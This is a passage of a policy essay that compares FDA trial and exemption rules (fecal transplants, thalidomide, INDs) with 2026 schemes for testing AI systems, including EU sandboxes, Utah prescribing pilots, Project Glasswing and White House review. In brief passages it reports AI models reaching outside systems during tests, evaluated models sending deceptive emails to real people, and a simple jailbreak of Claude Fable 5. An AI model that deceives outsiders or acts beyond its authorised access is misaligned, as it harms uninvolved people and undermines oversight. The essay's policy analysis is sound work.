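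This protection works only against companies that apply for a licence. A stool bank operating under the exemption never applies, so it can offer a similar product without paying for trials. Lietzan argues that no rational firm would invest in a product that had to compete with unlicensed substitutes.

But several firms did invest. Rebiotix received fast-track status, which speeds up FDA review, in late June 2013, just after the agency had backed down on requiring INDs. Seres and others continued too. Lietzan suggests they may have expected the FDA to remove the unlicensed competition once it approved a product. Some may have seen stool products as a first use for technology that could later treat other diseases, or believed that FDA approval would itself attract customers. If the first explanation is right, the exemption did limited damage to the incentive to invest because companies didn't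 expect it to last. The damage would have been much greater if the FDA had promised to make the exemption permanent.

Rachel Sachs and Carolyn Edelstein, who worked for OpenBiome, disputed the case for exclusivity itself. In Lietzan's summary, they argue that the public accepts high prices so that companies will bring it new drugs, and they see little reason to pay those prices when the same drug is already cheap and widely available. Lietzan replies that patients notice the rise in price but not the research that preceded it. The same thing happens when a company tests one of the thousands of old prescription drugs still sold in the United States without approval.

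Sachs and Edelstein are right that patients could already get the stool, but only a licence brings inspected manufacturing, a label that the FDA has checked, and the agency's power to demand further trials if a problem appears. Whether this is worth the higher price depends on how dangerous the unlicensed version is, and the exemption did little to help anyone find out. The unlicensed version was not always cheap, either; Lietzan cites reports of procedures that cost as much as $10,000.

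### Patients who could not wait

The main reply to these criticisms is that people were dying while the companies ran their trials. Lietzan cites an estimate of perhaps 100,000 American deaths a year from *C. difficile*. That figure overstates how many deaths the exemption could prevent, because it covers all infections and the exemption applied only to those that standard therapies had failed to cure. But many of the patients who qualified were old and frail, and another relapse could kill some of them.

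Diane Hoffmann and others argued in 2017 that if patients could get FMT only in trials, those who didn't meet the entry criteria or were unwilling to risk a placebo would go without. Lietzan thinks this concern is somewhat overblown because the FDA has long let seriously ill patients use experimental drugs outside trials. Even then, the doctor needs an IND for the patient. For a gastroenterologist in a small practice, this brings back much of the paperwork the exemption was supposed to remove.

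The 2013 decision looks right given what the FDA knew at the time. It had one small but striking randomised trial, a dangerous disease and no licensed alternative, and patients could perform the procedure at home if doctors refused. The same terms are harder to defend from about 2017, when Rebiotix was enrolling patients in its phase 3 trial and OpenBiome was supplying a national market. By then the FDA could have asked for more in return for access, such as requiring doctors to tell eligible patients about open trials before treating them, or to enter every patient in a registry.

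American drug law already has a model for this, the treatment IND. It lets doctors give an experimental drug to many seriously ill patients outside the main trial, but only while the company is actively seeking approval and has a controlled trial under way or complete. Lietzan points out that stool banks didn't fit this model because many of the doctors they supplied were only treating patients, and nobody was necessarily working towards a licence for the stool they used.

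### Reporting, deadlines and unfinished drafts

The FDA asked doctors to report harm but did not make reporting a condition of the exemption. In 2019, after drug-resistant bacteria from donor stool killed a patient, its notice still only encouraged health professionals and patients to report side effects, according to Today's Geriatric Medicine. Doctors also did not have to tell the agency how many people they had treated. The FDA therefore could not calculate a rate of harm, because it knew neither how many patients had been harmed nor how many had been treated. Few reports could have meant that FMT was safe or that doctors weren't reporting.

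The agency dealt with new dangers through separate safety notices. In June 2019 the FDA's *Information Pertaining to Additional Safety Protections Regarding Use of Fecal Microbiota* (2019) called for extra protections in all investigational use, and the agency later gave advice on screening for harmful strains of *E. coli* and for the virus that causes COVID-19. This was quicker than rewriting the policy, but a doctor who read only the 2013 guidance would have found no mention of these tests.

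The "interim" exemption also had no end date, and the FDA had little reason to change it quickly, since most doctors and patients liked it and any change would upset someone. The agency waited until September 2019, six years after the policy began, to announce a public hearing in the Federal Register (2019). The hearing would examine, among other things, how the policy had affected the development of FMT. Healio's *FDA hears testimony on enforcement discretion of FMT for C. diff* (2019) reported that manufacturers, researchers, doctors and patients discussed the policy's effects at the hearing that November, including those on trial enrollment and the care of very sick patients. The FDA issued its final policy three years later.

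The drafts confused people about what the law allowed. The FDA stated in its 2014 notice that the draft was not for implementation. Yet Lietzan, who had served on an expert group on the regulation of these transplants, wrote in 2019 that the FDA had stopped exercising discretion for stool banks in 2014. The American Gastroenterological Association described the policy as "most recently updated" by the 2016 draft, which had not changed it. In 2021 Edelstein's guide still had to tell doctors that they could use banked stool without an IND.

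Such mistakes can do harm. A hospital that mistakes a draft for the law may turn away patients whom it could legally treat. A company may invest because it believes that its unlicensed competitors have already lost their exemption. Stool banks did learn from the drafts what was coming, but the warning lasted for more than six years, so it wasn't much help in planning.

### A checklist for writing an exemption

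The author of a similar exemption, for a treatment or for an AI system, would have to make these choices:

- Who may use the exemption, and who may supply them? A rule written for individual users can also create a market for one large supplier. If a regulator exempts hospitals that want to test an AI model, it should decide whether the developer serving all of them needs separate permission.
- When does someone qualify? "Not responding to standard therapies" leaves room for judgment. A fixed number of failed treatments would be easier to check but would exclude some people in urgent need.
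- Whose consent is enough? A patient can accept most of the risks of FMT personally. The user of an AI model can't consent for other people whom the model might harm, so consent would have to do less of the work.
- Who does the safety testing, and which tests are compulsory? The rule can refer to a separate list, so that the regulator can add a test without reopening the whole policy.
- How many people may one source reach? A regulator could set a cap and require fuller oversight above it. This would be less drastic than banning central suppliers and safer than leaving them unlimited.
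- What must users report? They should report the number of people exposed as well as the harms, because neither figure means much alone.
- What evidence should the exemption produce? Users might have to join a registry, or offer people a place in a trial first. Each requirement adds some of the burden that the exemption was meant to remove, so it should answer a question that the regulator needs to settle before licensing.
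- How can the regulator stop one unsafe use without stopping them all? It needs a power to suspend a single supplier or product, and a way to tell users quickly.
- What ends the exemption? It could expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it, or when a licensed alternative becomes available. A fixed date is more predictable, but it could leave people without access if the trials run late.
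- What happens to a draft revision? The regulator could commit to adopting or withdrawing it within, say, a year, and state at the top of every draft which rules apply in the meantime.

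## The exemptions and trials under which AI systems are used now

Europe, Utah and California already let companies try some AI systems on real people before the ordinary rules apply in full. Each of these schemes relaxes an existing rule, as the FDA's exemption for stool did. The United States has no such rule to relax for frontier models, so the arrangements for them are mostly promises to withhold a model or let someone inspect it before release.

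### Research and testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It does not apply to systems or models developed and used solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)), or to research, testing or development on any other system before it goes on the market or into use (Article 2(8)). A developer decides for itself that it qualifies for these exclusions, without needing approval, and has nothing to report under the Act. The Article 2(8) exclusion ends when the developer launches the product.

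Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that makes software to screen job applicants can test it on old applications without having to comply with the Act. To test it on people applying for actual jobs, the company has two supervised routes.

One is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. The company agrees a plan with a national authority, which then supervises its development and testing for a limited time. A sandbox gives less relief than an IND because the company still has to comply with the Act, but it can't be fined under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for any harm to others. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced. At the end, the authority writes an exit report that the company can use as evidence of compliance.

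Article 60 provides the other route, for testing high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The company sends a test plan to the national authority and registers the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may generally start, unless national law requires an explicit answer. An IND sponsor also waits 30 days. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. The company must report serious incidents, and then fix the problem, suspend the test or end it.

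Article 61 says the company must get people's consent after telling them what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data. Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would defeat the test and the test does not harm the people involved.

Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. This is a sensible safeguard for hiring, since an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but it would do little once a model has helped someone break into a hospital's computers. The article covers high-risk uses rather than general-purpose models, so it would apply to a hiring tool built on a frontier model but not to the release of the model itself.

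The timetable has also slipped. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give countries another year to set up sandboxes, and to postpone the duties for uses such as hiring until December 2027. Until then, companies have less reason to use either route, because they can sell a hiring tool without meeting the rules that the test would prepare them for.

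### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's schemes are much smaller. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a state rule for one product, but only with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

In October 2026 the state authorised an AI from Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

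- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- Up to the 500th, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

One hundred patients are too few to show that serious mistakes are rare. If the physicians found none, the true rate could still be about 3%. If they found none in 500, it could still be about 0.6%. That result may be good enough for acne creams, because few of the mistakes would do lasting damage, but it would be weak evidence for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

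Nolla's permission under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the day it launches the service and notifies the office, though the parties can extend it. The agreement specifies that the state is not endorsing the product. Anyone the AI physically harms keeps any legal remedies the agreement doesn't waive. The agreement gives Nolla a firmer position than doctors had under the FDA's policy on fecal transplants, which did not bind the agency.

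An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes it as the first in the country to authorise AI to renew prescriptions autonomously. Patients can get another 30, 60 or 90 days of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and physicians then review a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is better than using a single total, because a system that handles blood-pressure drugs well may still make mistakes with diabetes drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) also sets a twelve-month term, in this case from signing.

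In a letter on 20 April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. The board is not a party to the agreement and could only recommend a suspension. Less than six months later, Utah went further and approved Nolla's pilot, in which the AI chooses the first treatment rather than renewing a doctor's choice.

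The disagreement is partly about what a renewal involves. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* treats renewals as routine work that slows clinics down. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objected that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether a laboratory test is overdue, or whether a new medicine interacts with the old one. Public Citizen has a good point about drugs that need monitoring. A physician who reviews 250 renewals will notice an error that is visible in the record, but may miss a side effect that the AI never asked about.

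### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also lets companies remove human supervision of self-driving cars in stages. A company first gets a permit to test its cars with a safety driver, then one to test them without a driver, and finally a deployment permit for public use. It also needs separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

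Under rules the DMV announced in April 2026, a company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles, or a heavy truck for 500,000, before moving to the next stage. Fifty thousand miles is enough to reveal frequent faults but almost nothing about fatal crashes, since human driving in the United States results in roughly one death every 80 million miles.

Companies must report collisions and certain failures to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend a permit. Testing permits expire unless the company renews them, but deployment permits have no fixed end date. Passengers choose to get into the car, but pedestrians and other drivers haven't agreed to take part, and the DMV doesn't require anyone to ask them.

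The best-known suspension involved Cruise, which General Motors owned. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal safety regulators.

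The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company went back to an earlier stage but could continue its research. When the facts are still in dispute, this is easier to justify than stopping the research entirely. But the DMV took three weeks to act, partly because it relied on Cruise for much of the evidence. A similar scheme for AI would have the same weakness if only the developer had records of what its model had done.

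### Project Glasswing

No American regulator runs a scheme like these for frontier models. The nearest thing to an early trial is a program that a developer set up itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided against a general release and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

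Glasswing was mainly meant to give defenders a head start before other models caught up. It looks a little like the first phase of a drug trial, in which a small group tries the product under supervision, but that phase is meant to find out whether the drug is safe enough for more people to take. Glasswing's purpose was closer to that of the FDA's stool exemption, where evidence was only a by-product.

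Anthropic promised to publish what it had learned within 90 days. It chose the partners, set the terms and could end the program at any time. The partners agreed to take part, but if one had misused the model or let someone steal access to it, anyone with vulnerable software could have been harmed. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards. The government soon forced that model and Mythos out of public access for a time.

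### Thirty days for the government

The federal government had some access to frontier models before Glasswing. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for security testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to make such access more regular.

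Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The partners would use their early access to strengthen important systems.

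The order therefore describes three groups of users: the government, trusted partners and eventually the public. But it sets no test that a model must pass to move from one group to the next. Officials may share their assessment with the developer, but the order gives them no new power to delay the release if the assessment is alarming. It explicitly rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence. The tests it calls for cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biological viruses might not qualify.

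An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. The president postponed its signing in May, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein defend the draft but take the harm from delay seriously, and they doubt whether CAISI has the staff. They note that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models to examine at once under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review. They also accept that choosing trusted partners lets officials favor some companies over others. They still prefer a settled process to government access through back channels on terms that change from case to case.

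The White House finalised the framework on 3 August but has kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its terms from sources and other reports. The framework apparently covers only closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't publish. Developers are to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and the government will hold it in a secure environment and log who uses it. Access for the developer's own staff may also be limited during the review, which would be unusually strict because companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it. One source told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", which help determine which models it covers.

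There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train a model to do well on published tests and attackers could learn from them. But this doesn't explain why the definitions and deadlines are secret too. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Doctors could at least read the FDA's drafts on fecal transplants, though the drafts confused people.

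Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies have already learned what happens. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch it broadly.

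Both events happened before the framework existed, so they can't show how it works, but they suggest that OpenAI thought it needed the government's agreement. If so, developers now face some of the delay of a licence but few of its protections. An IND sponsor knows what to file and how long the FDA has to object, and can challenge a refusal. OpenAI had to wait 12 days for an answer, and no published rule required the government to give one.

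### The September accord and its auditors

The order deals with one review before release. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord that is more about continuing supervision. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

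- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The controls should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Nolan reports that in July, two models that Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. These cases are a problem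 for any rule that starts at release, because the victims had no connection with the test.

The accord creates no legal duties. The president told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In October he announced a task force to follow up on the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

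The original accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the SI Force and the companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies will also "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by then.

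Hiring an auditor is a useful first deadline because it is easy to verify. But the auditors will arrive a month before the companies have to settle the standards for the audit, which the companies write themselves, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, and the SI Force has no power to stop a release if a report is bad. An auditor with good access could still find a problem that the company had missed, but people outside the company might not hear about it.

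### How the schemes compare with an IND

A trial under an IND has a planned end and a defined group of patients, who must normally consent. The sponsor follows a written protocol and reports serious harm to the FDA, which can stop the study. The table shows each AI arrangement's score on these features.

| Arrangement | Defined subjects | Consent | Protocol | Reporting | Power to stop | End date |
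|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU research exclusions | No | No | No | No | No | Partly: market launch ends the pre-market exclusion |
| EU sandbox | Partly: depends on the plan | Partly: depends on the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU real-world test | Yes | Yes, with an exception for police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: six months, plus six |
| Utah pilots | Yes: patients using one service | Partly: patients choose the service | Yes | Partly: physicians review prescriptions | Yes | Yes: 12 months, extendable |
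| California driverless testing | No: anyone on the road | Partly: passengers only | Partly: approved areas and conditions | Yes | Yes | Partly: renewable permit |
| Project Glasswing | Partly: chosen partners, but not outsiders at risk | Partly: partners only | Partly: defensive work only | Partly: a promised public report | Anthropic only | No |
| June 2026 order | No | No | Partly: classified tests | Partly: government sees the model | No new power | Yes: up to 30 days |
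| September 2026 accord | No | No | Partly: companies' own standards | Partly: to the board | No outside power | No |

The narrowest AI systems operate under the most complete schemes. A physician checks the first 100 patients of a system that prescribes acne treatment in Utah, while a model that can break into computers across the internet may have only the developer's promises and a short private review. This is partly because Utah can identify everyone who receives an acne prescription, but nobody can list the people a hacking model might harm, let alone ask for their consent. A government could still require a protocol, outside reporting and a way to stop the release, because none of these depends on knowing the victims in advance.

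### Whether an open research preview is a trial

Developers sometimes call a public release a "research preview". OpenAI used the term in November 2022 when it released ChatGPT, which was free to try, and said it wanted to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and, by analysts' estimates, 100 million within about two months.

The release wasn't a trial in any of the senses in the table. Anyone in a supported country could join, and people whom a user might deceive or harass had no say. Users accepted terms of service, which is much weaker consent than Article 61 requires. OpenAI published no protocol that fixed how many people would take part, which harms it would count or what result would make it withdraw the product. It began selling a paid version in February 2023. The label also wouldn't bring such a release within the EU's exclusion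 for testing before launch, because the Act treats a product that a company supplies commercially as on the market even if it is free.

OpenAI learned from the preview. It could see the conversations on its own servers, so it had far better information about how people used ChatGPT than the FDA ever had about stool transplants. But it had no duty to share what it found, and it alone decided what counted as a problem.

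A developer could make a preview more like a trial without changing the product much. It could publish the harms it will look for, admit 10,000 users, and let an outside body see the incident reports before admitting the next 100,000. The wait between stages is probably the main reason a company in a race with competitors would refuse, unless they had to wait too.

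## Running the trial stage: what drug sponsors must do and what AI developers would

A drug sponsor must tell the FDA how many people it will expose to the drug, which harms it will look for and what it finds. This duty dates from the early 1960s, when a company's trial of a sleeping pill turned out to be closer to a sales campaign.

### Thalidomide and the thousand doctors

Before 1962 a company could give an unapproved drug to doctors for testing without first applying to the FDA. The agency saw the evidence only when the company wanted to sell the drug, and then had 60 days to object. If it did nothing, the drug was approved automatically. In an oral history for the FDA, Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day. She understood that a drug had once been approved because somebody forgot.

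The drug company Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, which had been sold in Europe since about 1957. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than studies. She and her colleagues kept finding the application incomplete, which prevented automatic approval. Early in 1961 she read in a medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked what it might do to a fetus. Merrell had studied it only in late pregnancy. That November the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

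American patients received thalidomide even though Kelsey's review kept it out of pharmacies. Merrell had given the FDA a list of 30 or 40 doctors who were testing the drug. In April 1962 the agency demanded a complete list and learned that the company had supplied more than a thousand doctors. Time's 1962 report *The Thalidomide Disaster* put the number at 1,231. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 patients received the pills, at least 207 of them while pregnant. Merrell had told doctors outside the core group that the drug was about to reach the market and that they needn't bother much with records.

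FDA staff then visited the doctors one by one. They linked ten births with limb defects to the trial supplies and at least seven more to pills obtained abroad, but nobody could count the miscarriages. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia counts all 17 births among the trial patients, but the breakdown given here is from Kelsey, who was much closer to the investigation.

Poor information about who had the drug also hid the pattern. A German researcher, H. Weicker, asked American medical centers whether they had seen more of these births. Only one had, and it was in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. But Weicker believed thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he expected cases all over the country and discounted the ones in Cincinnati. If he had known where the pills had gone, those cases would have been evidence against the drug.

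Congress had been arguing over drug reform for years, and it now passed a law unanimously. Companies would have to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell one just because the FDA had missed a deadline. Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement for patients' consent, since many people who took thalidomide hadn't known it was experimental. Regulations that followed in 1963 required a company to apply to the FDA before the first human test, name its investigators and report alarming side effects immediately.

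In 1967, the FDA set up a unit to inspect investigators and enforce these rules. It had caught some investigators falsifying records and, as with thalidomide, had found out too late how widely an experimental drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, had spread.

### What a sponsor has to do

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), which the FDA has amended many times, sets out the sponsor's current duties. The sponsor files a protocol for each planned study. The protocol must state the study's purpose, who may take part, roughly how many people will be enrolled, how the researchers will set the dose, and how they will monitor for harm. It also names the doctors running the study, so the FDA knows who has the drug.

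Unless the FDA objects during the 30-day wait, the study may then start. An independent ethics board must also approve it and keep reviewing it, and participants must normally give informed consent. Testing usually takes three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people, to find out how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises.
- Phase 2 tests whether it works in patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred of them, and looks for common short-term side effects.
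- Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people, and should show whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

A sponsor doesn't need the FDA's permission to move from phase 1 to phase 2. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can begin another study as soon as it has sent the FDA the protocol and the ethics board has approved it, without waiting another 30 days. The FDA relies instead on its power to stop the work, and on the sponsor's knowledge that a bad study won't win a licence.

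If a participant dies or nearly dies, and there is evidence that the drug was responsible, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven days unless the reaction was a known risk. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, such as one that puts a participant in hospital. The 15-day rule also covers animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no participant has been hurt. The sponsor also files an annual report that gives the number of people who entered each study, dropped out or died.

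During the trial, the sponsor may not promote the drug as safe or effective, distribute it commercially or test-market it. To charge participants, the sponsor needs written permission from the FDA and must show that the drug is too expensive for the trial to go ahead otherwise. It can recover only the direct cost of supplying the drug, not its spending on research. It also can't prolong a trial once it seems to have enough data to apply for a licence. These rules would have prohibited much of what Merrell did.

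Expanded access lets seriously ill patients use an experimental drug outside a trial if they have no comparable alternative, but this access mustn't interfere with the research. A company that wants to charge for large-scale access has to show that enough people are joining its trials. The FDA can also halt an uncontrolled study that draws participants away from a controlled one. It had no such power over doctors who used stool under the 2013 policy, because they weren't working under an IND.

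### A protocol for a frontier model

A developer testing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could follow this route fairly closely. Under its protocol, the developer might test whether people can use the model for attacks despite its safeguards. The nearest equivalent to a dose is how much the model can do unsupervised: which tools it controls, whether it can reach the internet, and how long it works before a person checks the results.

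The first stage might involve 50 experienced testers working on isolated copies of real systems. A few hundred organisations could then use the model on their own software, followed by several thousand customers whose identities the developer has checked. At each step the developer should increase either the number of users or the model's freedom to act, but not both, so that the cause is easier to find if something goes wrong.

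The number of users in an AI trial is a weaker guide to risk than the number of patients in a drug trial. Most of the 80 people in a phase 1 drug trial can be harmed only by their own dose, and nobody in the trial is trying to make the drug cause harm. If 80 people use a hacking model, one of them may attack a thousand companies even if the other 79 do nothing dangerous. Volunteers who pass an identity check are among the people least likely to attempt an attack, so the developer has to recruit people to act as attackers.

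Incident reports should carry over better, provided that the rule defines an incident. Settling on a definition can take a long time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. The IND rule avoids some of this trouble by listing outcomes such as death and hospitalisation. An AI rule could start with deaths, serious injuries, theft of the model's weights and unauthorised access to someone else's computers. It should also copy the duty to report laboratory findings, so that when testers find a dangerous weakness, the developer has to disclose it before a criminal uses it.

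But a developer may never hear about the worst incidents. A patient's doctor usually knows which drug the patient took, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can at least search its records after an attack. Khan points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't observe what people do with them.

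The developer should also write its stopping rule before the trial begins. The researchers in the Amsterdam trial of stool transplants decided in advance how large a difference would justify stopping early. A developer could commit to shutting the trial down if the model enters any outside system without permission, and to disabling a particular function if ordinary testers can get around its safeguards and produce working attacks. Without this commitment, the developer will be tempted to explain away bad results when a launch is close.

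AI developers can stop a trial faster than drug companies can. Merrell did not report that it had completed its recall until July 1962, almost eight months after the German withdrawal, while a company can turn off a model on its own servers within hours. Developers lose this advantage once they publish a model's weights, so a trial of an open-weight model would have to finish before then for its stopping rule to work.

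The limits on charging would probably meet the most resistance. If the drug rule were copied directly, a developer might recover the cost of the computing that runs the model, but not the much larger cost of developing it. That would give it a strong reason to finish the trial quickly, and perhaps carelessly. But if the developer could sell to unlimited customers during the trial, the trial would be no different from a launch. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer charge normal prices but cap the number of users at each stage. It would lose some revenue, and it would still have to complete the trial before selling without a cap.

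### People who never agreed to take part

Consent is much harder to apply to AI trials. The IND rules define a subject as someone who participates in the study, either by taking the drug or as a control, and the ethics board exists to protect subjects. If a trial user attacked a hospital with the model and the hospital lost its records, neither the hospital nor its patients would be subjects. In July 2026, models under evaluation in a British government test sent deceptive emails to people outside the test, whom no consent form given to the testers could have covered.

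Drug regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem. When a pregnant woman takes a drug, Kelsey said, "you are exposing, in fact, two people". The mother can at least decide for the child and usually wants what is best for it. An AI user has no such relationship with a stranger whose computer the model can break into.

The FDA also allows trials on people who can't consent, but only in narrow circumstances, such as when researchers are testing an emergency treatment on unconscious patients and can't find a relative in time. The sponsor must file a separate IND for the study and may not start until the FDA gives written permission, even if 30 days pass without a response. The researchers must also consult the community where they plan to work and publish their plans beforehand.

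An AI regulator could adopt much of this for any trial that puts outsiders at serious risk. It could require explicit permission, a public description of the trial, and an ethics board member to represent people who might be harmed. But the medical exception is for patients who may benefit directly from the treatment. The hospital might benefit if defenders used the model to find flaws in its software, but it might equally bear the risk without benefiting. Insurance or a compensation fund would help, although money is a poor remedy for an attack that kills someone.

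Requiring consent from everyone a model might affect would be unreasonable, because one refusal out of millions would block every trial. Societies usually deal with risks to outsiders through safety standards and liability instead. But in medicine, consent also justifies risks that would otherwise be unacceptable. A patient with a deadly disease may decide that a 1% chance of dying from the treatment is worth taking. A developer can't make that decision for strangers, so a trial that endangers them needs a much lower limit on risk than one that endangers only its volunteers.

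Isolated systems keep most of the danger away from outsiders in the early stages, but eventually the developer needs to know how the model behaves on the real internet with ordinary users. A regulator's explicit permission matters most at that point, and the drug rules are a poor model for this step because they have no formal approval step between phases.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

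In June 2026 the American government forced a frontier model out of general use for the first time. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forbidding the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were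 necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's account from that day. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

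Researchers at Amazon discovered the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model Anthropic tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

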